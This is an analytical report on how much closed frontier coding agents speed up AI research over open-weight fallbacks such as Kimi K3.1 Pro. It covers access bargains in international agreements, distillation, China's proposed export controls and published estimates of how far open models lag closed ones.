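# How much closed frontier coding agents speed up AI research compared with open-weight models

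## The question and the right comparison

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and work through many steps with little supervision. AI companies now use coding agents to build their next models. The strongest agents in late 2026 are paid services from a few companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company can cut off a customer. Other capable models are free to download, and a government or laboratory that has downloaded one can keep using it. The question is how much faster a laboratory with a downloaded model would do AI research if it could also use the paid agents. The answer matters to any state considering whether to offer or withhold the agents in an international agreement on AI.

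### What coding agents do in AI research

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a budget. A researcher types a goal, and the harness passes it to the model with a list of available tools. When the model's reply includes a request to open a file or run a command, the harness does so and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the budget runs out. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) is about how changes to the harness affect an agent's quality. The same model can do better or worse work depending on its harness, but the basic loop is public. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, published a minimal open-source agent for teaching and research, so a laboratory that has only a downloaded model can still turn that model into an agent.

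AI research involves much more than programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that splits the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Researchers first took up agents in the building phase. In January 2026, code for research and its infrastructure was the largest category of agent output among OpenAI's researchers. By August, they also used agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of agent output.

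In a November 2026 follow-up, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own staff. Still, the differences are useful to know because an agent that speeds up one phase of research doesn't speed up the others.

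Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Anthropic's model Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated the debugging flag at fault. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

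Agents also make experiments run faster. Much of the computing in AI happens in kernels, small programs that do one core calculation on a graphics chip, so a faster kernel lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked at the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips in the least time. Entrants change the model's architecture, write kernels and improve the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model during training). At least one idea from the contest, the Muon optimizer, has gone into full-size models, and by April 2026 four recent contributions in the contest's record were credited to AI agents.

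Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model, asking it to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training.

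### Who can use a model, and who can take it away

A closed model runs only on its maker's computers. Outsiders use it through the maker's service, and the maker can refuse or withdraw access. Anyone with the right hardware can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Its maker can stop publishing new versions but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

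Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A laboratory with the weights can run and adapt the model, which is enough to build a coding agent, but it can't retrace how the model was developed.

The closed companies also sell more than a model. Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter Interconnects (2026) that they gain a lot from designing the model, harness, tools and serving hardware to work together, whereas an open model has to work in many different settings. If he is right, comparing the models alone understates what the closed companies' customers get. The comparison should therefore be between whole agents, with each model in the best harness available to its user.

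### The bargain

From here on, "provider" means the state or company that controls access to closed agents, and "recipient" means the state or laboratory that wants that access.

The idea of trading access to AI for cooperation predates coding agents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes, as one of its more speculative proposals, an international body that would distribute safe AI technology, with membership as a reward for countries that accept rules such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists international cooperation on AI governance among the motives a leading state may have for sharing, along with economic growth and technological independence in poorer countries. Closed agents suit such a bargain in one respect, because the provider can cut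 off access if the recipient breaks the agreement. This gives the recipient a continuing reason to comply, which a gift of model weights would not.

The trouble is that the recipient of a coding agent could use it to build its own frontier models (the most capable of their time), whereas food aid or medical software does little for a rival's AI programme. Anthropic says it would like the world to have the option of slowing AI development, but worries that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". It adds that whoever quietly carries on during a pause could take the lead.

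A separate concern is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic urged American policymakers to disrupt Chinese laboratories' efforts to distil American models. Distillation copies the agent, and a provider could try to block it while still selling access. Safeguards against copying would not remove the research speedup, because customers get that by using the agent as intended.

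### Why the fallback is the baseline

If the provider says no, the recipient's researchers fall back on the best tools they would have without the closed agents, rather than writing every line by hand. In late 2026, that fallback includes at least strong open-weight models in a good harness.

What refusal takes away is thus the difference between closed agents and the fallback. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's output, compared with having no such tools. Marginal uplift is the ratio of two such factors:

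marginal uplift = researcher uplift with closed agents ÷ researcher uplift with the fallback

Suppose a laboratory's researchers finish 10 experiments a month without AI, 20 with closed agents and 18 with open-weight ones. The closed agents double output compared with no AI, but their marginal uplift over the open-weight agents is 2 / 1.8, or about 1.11, which is an 11% gain. If the provider refused access, the laboratory would use the open-weight agents and finish 2 fewer experiments a month. A provider that considered only the doubling might conclude that it should never share its agents.

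The provider can learn very little from the headline number alone. In two invented examples, agents that quadrupled output would have a marginal uplift of 1.11 if the fallback multiplied output by 3.6, while agents that doubled output would have a marginal uplift of 1.67 if the fallback multiplied it by 1.2. To know what it is withholding, the provider needs the multipliers for both its agents and the fallback, measured for the same researchers doing the same work at the same date.

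Well-known figures on this subject measure the speedup over working without AI, not over working with open-weight models. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if it were exact, it would still need to be divided by the equivalent figure for open-weight models, which the poll did not provide.

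### From researchers to months

A higher output per researcher does not make a research programme faster by the same factor, and three quantities need keeping apart.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, describes a researcher uplift of X as AI being as useful as having every researcher work X times faster at everything they do, not only at coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took 2 times as its median estimate of coding uplift in 2026. The inputs it weighed included a private estimate of 1.7 times for AI-research labour as a whole.

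Research speed-up is the factor by which the whole programme goes faster after accounting for fixed computing power. It is smaller than researcher uplift because faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that speed-up is roughly researcher uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With no growth in computing power, an uplift of 2.83 becomes a speed-up of 1.77. The exponents are rough estimates, and Kwa presents his modelling as his own opinion, with which some METR colleagues disagree. Anthropic reports that human code review also became a bottleneck as agents wrote more of its code.

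The lead is the number of months by which the provider's AI research is ahead of the recipient's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes the United States to be about seven months ahead of China, and points out that a state's reasons for signing an agreement may depend sensitively on that gap. The lead differs from the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A recipient could be much further behind than the open models are if it has few chips, or closer if it has good private models.

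In the invented example, a marginal uplift of 1.11 raised to the power 0.55 gives a research speed-up of about 1.06. If that held for a year, the recipient would cover ground that would otherwise have taken about 12.7 months, so access would shorten the provider's lead by about three weeks. This arithmetic assumes Greenblatt's exponent, the same computing power with or without access, and no feedback from better models to faster research. A real estimate follows the same steps, starting from the actual fallback and measured differences between the agents.

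### Two first answers

People who meet this question tend to reach quickly for one of two answers.

One view is that open models are now so close to closed ones that refusal achieves nothing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, "genuinely capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks" that made Anthropic's fortune. Mozilla concludes that open models have caught up on capability and price. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model matched the best closed model that had been on public sale 93 days earlier. On this view, a provider that refuses gives up something it could have traded for a signature, and the recipient loses a few per cent of its speed. Lambert thinks closed agents keep a real edge, but he calls claims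 that self-improvement will give their makers an unassailable advantage "overblown".

The opposite answer is that small differences matter because faster research compounds. A laboratory that gets 6% more done this year ends the year with a better model, which then does more of the next year's research, so a gain that looked like three weeks may grow. Anthropic holds that even if its models never learn to choose good research problems, a conservative reading of its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", though that evidence comes from inside one company with ample chips. A short lag can also mean a large difference in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for 2026, and Anthropic says the length of task that AI can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. If open models follow the same curve, the recipient's agents would manage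 tasks about half as long as closed agents can (arithmetic).

Both camps can accept the same estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They disagree about how much a few months' difference between agents changes a lab's output, and about how much of any gain is lost to shortages of chips and human attention before it can help improve the next model.

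## What the recipient would use if access were refused

A recipient that cannot buy closed agents has up to three substitutes. It can download open-weight models, it can use unpublished models from its own laboratories, and some of its researchers may keep using closed agents despite the ban. Its fallback is the best mix of these. This differs a good deal between China, which has several strong AI laboratories, and a middle power that has good engineers but no such laboratory.

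### Models that anyone can download

The maker of a new open-weight model usually sells it through its own service first and publishes the weights days or weeks later. Until then, the maker can still refuse customers or change its plans. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* describes the stir in July 2026 when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised the weights for 27 July. Moonshot met that date, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

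Lags are now short enough for a 12-day difference to matter. Raschka puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the closed model it matched, counting from the day its weights came out. Counting from the day it went on sale, 12 days earlier, would give 52 days (my calculation), almost a fifth less. The date the weights came out is the right one for a recipient that fears being cut off.

Model size is also given as two numbers, total and active parameters. The largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The total determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active number largely determines how much computation each token requires. The table lists four of the strongest downloadable models, with sizes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Quartz (2026) and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

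| Model | Maker | Total / active parameters | On sale or announced | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large businesses |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's own, with similar conditions |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | 3 August 2026 | Planned for the following week | Alibaba's own |
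| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Amazon's own; commercial use allowed |

The recipient could also use models from three other Chinese developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, and DeepSeek has since released V4.1 Flash. Xiaomi makes MiMo-V2.6-Pro. As of October, the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) counted no model above 2 trillion parameters from any of the three.

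Among American companies, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of a model it had kept proprietary since April, in October. The Indian Express notes that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher than Muse Spark Open on a test of coding agents in a terminal. Ergo later beat it on every coding test that Amazon (2026) published, though Amazon ran most of those tests itself. A recipient could use more than one model. In Moonshot's own comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat K3.1 Pro on one software-engineering test but scored well below it on most others.

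The licences differ in ways that could matter to a laboratory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lets "any person" use the model free of charge, with exceptions. A company that sells access to AI models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This condition would not apply to a public research institute but probably would to a commercial laboratory that competes with Moonshot. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that the Ergo licence lets users run, modify and redistribute the model, subject to Amazon's acceptable-use policy. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8 under a custom licence.

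The downloadable model can also have fewer features than the paid version. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, the paid Qwen3.8-Max adds image input, built-in tools and a longer default context (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

### What it takes to run one

A laboratory needs several data-centre chips working together to use these files, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. The Chinese technology site IT之家 calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, and that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it.

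Mint gives a minimum of four NVIDIA GB300 chips for the most compressed version of Ergo and sixteen for the full-precision version. If the requirement grows in proportion to total parameters, a compressed K3.1 Pro needs at least ten (4 × 2.8 ÷ 1.1). That is enough to run one copy, which can serve a limited number of agents at once. NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, says Qwen3.8 needs data-centre-scale computing and demonstrates it on a rack of 72 chips. Smaller models need much less hardware but are weaker. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on a general capability index, and the best that fits on one chip scored twenty-three below.

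Closed agents run on the provider's chips, so a recipient with access gets some of the provider's computing power along with the model. A recipient that falls back on open-weight models has to run them on its own or rented chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. Without access, a country short of chips therefore loses computing power as well as the model, and a comparison of the models' abilities alone would miss this. ChinaTalk describes China as still compute-constrained compared with the United States.

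A middle power could rent access to K3 instead of buying chips to run it. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights came out, most at about Moonshot's own price. But the middle power would then depend on those companies, and a provider state could press the ones within its jurisdiction to stop serving it.

Running a model well also takes staff. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 23% named the complexity of deployment, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. Open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies did no better with open models than small companies did, so Mozilla blamed the gap on tooling rather than budgets.

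The harness is easier to replace than the model. Ergo works with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Moonshot has its own harness, Kimi Code. A recipient that lost the American tools could still use OpenCode or Kimi Code, or build on a minimal agent like the one Valente published. It would take a test to find out whether these get as much out of an open model as Claude Code gets out of Claude.

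### Models the recipient keeps to itself

A country's best models are not always open-weight. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, without releasing its weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba claims that it beats Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*). If the claim holds up, counting only downloadable models already understates what a Chinese recipient could fall back on.

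A laboratory can also use its own models before anyone else. Moonshot's staff could use K3.1 Pro before it went on sale in October, and Raschka points out that other laboratories may also have reached their published scores earlier with private models. Sometimes the public version is deliberately weaker. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and Metro Libre reports that the released model solved 81% of the problems on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. That difference concerns hacking rather than AI research, but it shows that a laboratory's best model can differ from the one it releases.

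The fallback depends on who the recipient is. A Chinese laboratory has its own unreleased models and whatever its rivals choose to sell. Alibaba can use Qwen4-Max without limit, while Moonshot would have to buy it from a competitor. If the recipient is the Chinese state, and it is willing to make its companies share, the fallback is the best model any of them has. Anyone giving an estimate for "China" should state which of these cases they assume.

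Most middle powers have nothing comparable. France has Mistral, but Mistral Large 4 trailed K3.1 Pro on every coding test in Amazon's comparison. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. Such a model may be useful for other purposes, but it improves the fallback for AI research only if it beats the models researchers could already download. If refused access, a country in this position would have little to fall back on besides downloadable models and the hardware to run them.

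Qwen4-Max changes little for a middle power refused access by Anthropic and OpenAI. The country could buy access from Alibaba instead, but Alibaba could also cut it off.

### Closed agents that get past a ban

Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025. The following February, it said that Chinese laboratories had used many accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Axios reports millions of exchanges and names Moonshot among the accused. Anthropic competes with these companies and the count comes from its own records, so outsiders have to take the number largely on trust. If it is even roughly right, the exclusion was far from complete.

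Moonshot's published benchmarks also suggest that some people in Chinese laboratories can still use closed models. The company's comparison table, reproduced by IT之家, includes scores for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on tests that Moonshot labels internal, including one of long coding tasks. Somebody must have run those models on Moonshot's private tests in 2026, well after the exclusion began. However, a benchmark run involves far less use than a year of daily engineering, and another company may have done it on Moonshot's behalf.

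Neither piece of evidence shows how many Chinese engineers do their ordinary work in Claude Code or Codex, and an estimate needs that number. A ban probably disrupts this everyday use more than it disrupts copying a model, because speeding up research takes steady use by many people for months, while copying takes a burst of questions. A laboratory that relies on disguised accounts also risks losing them in the middle of a project and showing its unpublished code to a foreign rival.

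In the invented example from the first section, closed agents multiply output by 2 and open-weight agents by 1.8. If a quarter of the recipient's researchers keep using closed agents despite the ban, the fallback multiplies output by 1.85 on average (a quarter of 2 plus three quarters of 1.8), and marginal uplift falls from 1.11 to about 1.08. If half of them do, it falls to about 1.05. This assumes that researchers who break the ban still get the full benefit of closed agents, which is generous.

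Leakage through disguised customers also provides only the products that ordinary customers can buy. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. If an agreement offered the recipient something stronger than the products on general sale, leakage would replace only part of it.

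### Distillation, and why the fallback depends on access

Access to closed models may also improve open ones through distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. For the price of the queries, the laboratory gets some of the benefit of the research and computing that the stronger model's developer paid for. Records of an agent working through a long programming task are also useful for training, since they contain the intermediate steps as well as the finished code.

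The calculation so far assumes that a recipient refused closed agents would use Kimi, and that the refusal would not affect Kimi's quality. But if Kimi owes part of its quality to closed models, a refusal that stopped all access would also slow development of the next Kimi. This would hurt countries that had no part in the dispute, such as a middle power that relies on downloading Chinese models, because its fallback would depend partly on China's access to American ones.

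Nobody outside the laboratories knows how large this effect is, and those inside have reasons to give biased answers. Anthropic takes the effect seriously enough to lobby against it. Axios suggests that K3 "may itself reflect the power of U.S. technology". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains the latest gains differently, describing K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more computing spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In programming, running the code can show whether an attempt succeeded, so no stronger model is needed to supply an answer. A model could plausibly improve this way without learning from a stronger one. However, a company accused of copying would be unlikely to admit it in a product announcement, and a laboratory can both copy a stronger model and use reinforcement learning.

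Release lags before and after the ban give a rough check on its effect. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, came 130 days after the closed model it matched, by Raschka's measure. Kimi K3 came 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind, both after Anthropic had banned Chinese-owned companies. If Chinese laboratories had depended heavily on distillation and the ban had stopped it, the lag should have grown, but it shrank. Distillation may matter less than Anthropic fears, the ban may not have stopped it, or better training methods may have hidden a real loss. Anthropic's February statement is evidence for the second explanation, but three releases from two companies are too few to settle the question.

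An estimate should therefore treat the distillation effect as a delay to future open models and try several delay lengths. At Anthropic's pace of one doubling in task length every four months, a one-month delay would leave users of open models with agents that handle tasks about 16% shorter in the meantime. A delay of zero is a reasonable lower bound. The upper bound depends on how completely the provider could close off access, and experience since September 2025 suggests that it could not do so easily.

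### Whether new open models will keep coming

Open-weight models that people have already downloaded fall further behind newer models every month, so how useful this fallback remains depends on whether companies keep publishing new weights. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controlling their export.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The banned exports would include tools that generate malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure and high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control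 Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for most AI items.

The proposal would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk lists them:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer).
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the top ten of public rankings on any of several measures, including overall performance and how much people use it.

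Core technology here includes the weights, the source code and the methods for training and running the model. The computing threshold wouldn't cover any models yet, because the largest Chinese training runs are about a fifth of that size. Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 all exceed the parameter threshold. A company could keep its next model just under 2 trillion parameters, but the top-ten condition would probably still cover it if it performed well.

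Several exemptions soften this. The draft does not cover access through a maker's online service, so Chinese companies could keep selling access to Qwen4-Max abroad. It also does not cover technology that is already public, including through open-source release, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reports in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the ministry plans automatic licences for new open-source releases, but warns companies not to treat that plan as an exemption already in force.

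If licences were automatic, companies could keep publishing weights, and Beijing would have a record of each release and a procedure it could later tighten. Otherwise, a laboratory would need the ministry's approval before publishing each strong model's weights, and the ministry could refuse.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before transferring ownership abroad or licensing the technology to foreign users, and model weights are among the examples. It is less clear whether this rule covers posting weights on a public website. Akin wrote on 20 November that the technologies and activities covered were still unsettled. The ministry took comments until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal.

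Chinese companies have responded in different ways. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights during the registration period. ChinaTalk had expected the exemption for public technology to encourage companies to rush out large models before the rule became final. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights the day after the comment period closed, and promised to release smaller versions of the series.

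By keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, Alibaba went back to what it had done before August. Its own page for Qwen3.8 describes that model as the first of its top "Max" class to have open weights. Stan contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships, but this history complicates reading it as the start of a retreat. Alibaba may have been influenced by the draft rule, worries about hackers, or the wish to charge for a model it thinks can compete with Anthropic's. We can't tell from a single release which mattered most.

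A tighter rule would hurt a middle power much more than China. Export controls don't stop a Chinese laboratory from using Chinese models, so China would keep its own fallback and lose only what its laboratories learn from each other's published work. A middle power would keep its copy of K3.1 Pro but get no successor, and would then wait for an American or European open-weight model to pass K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, Raschka put the best American one 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

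### Describing a fallback

Anyone estimating marginal uplift should first describe the fallback in enough detail for someone else to check it. The table does this for two recipients in December 2026. The entries for the best model and its date will need updating first, probably at the next major release.

| Item | A leading Chinese laboratory | A middle power without a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
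| Best model | K3.1 Pro, or its own model if that is stronger | K3.1 Pro; Ergo if it avoids Chinese models |
| Date it became usable | 4 November for K3.1 Pro; earlier for an in-house model | 4 November for K3.1 Pro; 1 December for Ergo |
| Hardware to serve it | Its own chips, which it then can't use for experiments | At least ten GB300 chips per copy of K3.1 Pro (arithmetic) or four for Ergo; otherwise a rented service |
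| Harness | Kimi Code or an in-house tool | OpenCode or similar, with staff to maintain it |
| Own unreleased models | Yes; Alibaba, for example, has Qwen4-Max | Usually none that beats the downloadable models |
| Leakage | More than zero; try a range, such as 0 to 50% of researchers | Depends on who enforces the ban; try the same range |

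## How far open-weight models trail in capability

A recipient denied closed agents would in most cases work with Kimi K3.1 Pro or something close to it. Its loss depends on how much weaker that model is than the closed ones. People usually express this gap as a lag in months, and published estimates for 2026 range from about two months to eight or more. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from about two months to about eight, so they depend heavily on the method used.

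### Counting the days

An open model's lag at release is how many days earlier the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test came out. Raschka measured this with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October to put language models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, went on sale 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

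After that, the lag kept growing because no open model passed K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, Fable 5.1 had been on sale for 93 days, so a laboratory using the best open model was 93 days behind. Anthropic had meanwhile raised the top score to 368 with Fable 5.2, and it is not yet known how long open models will take to reach that score.

The lag usually quoted is the lag at release, which understates how far open models trail because the gap is smallest then. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November. A laboratory that used K3 for the whole period was behind by a calculated average of about 145 days, or nearly five months. An agreement that runs for years covers many such cycles, so the average lag is a better guide to how much the recipient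 would lose if refused access.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

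The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch defined "significantly better." Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in as few as 5% of those trials. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch also compares the 8-point difference to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose release dates are about eight and a half months apart. The same scores therefore give a lag of four, six or more than eight months, depending on how strictly one defines catching up.

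Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and 7 points on its index from January 2023 to October 2025. By that measure, open models lost a little ground in early 2026, then regained some when Kimi K3 came out. Mozilla put the gap on the index at 5 points on 1 September.

Mozilla's own estimate uses time horizons, which METR publishes for individual models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's figures, in what it calls a simplified reproduction, and got a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*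 (2026). Even so, its estimate is close to Epoch's.

Cloutier and colleagues chose a leading closed model and measured how long an open one took to pass it on a set of tests, most of which they ran themselves. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. More recently, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models, but this is based on three generations, and they chose which closed model started each one.

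The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the same model 2.2 months behind the closed model it matched on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general index of model capability.

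| Source | Open models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | 2.2 months at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
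| Mozilla | Trend to September 2026 | METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Four tests of agents | 4.8 and 6 months to pass a chosen closed model |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |

### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran the model on rented data-centre chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

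To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory, which separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this formula, a model's odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts ability into points, scaled so that every 200 points triple the odds.

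GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap puts GPT-5.5's odds at about 12 times V4 Pro's (3^2.3). The tripling is probably a rounded figure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the scale as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points, which would make GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times V4 Pro's.

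A factor of 12 or 14 in the odds of solving a task can make a large or tiny difference in test scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. With a gap that size, GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and roughly 60% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time. If V4 Pro already solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99%, so the two would look almost equal on a benchmark full of easy tasks.

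The results for software engineering fit this well:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of bugs from real open-source projects. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it. In each PortBench task, the model has to rebuild a command-line program in a different programming language.

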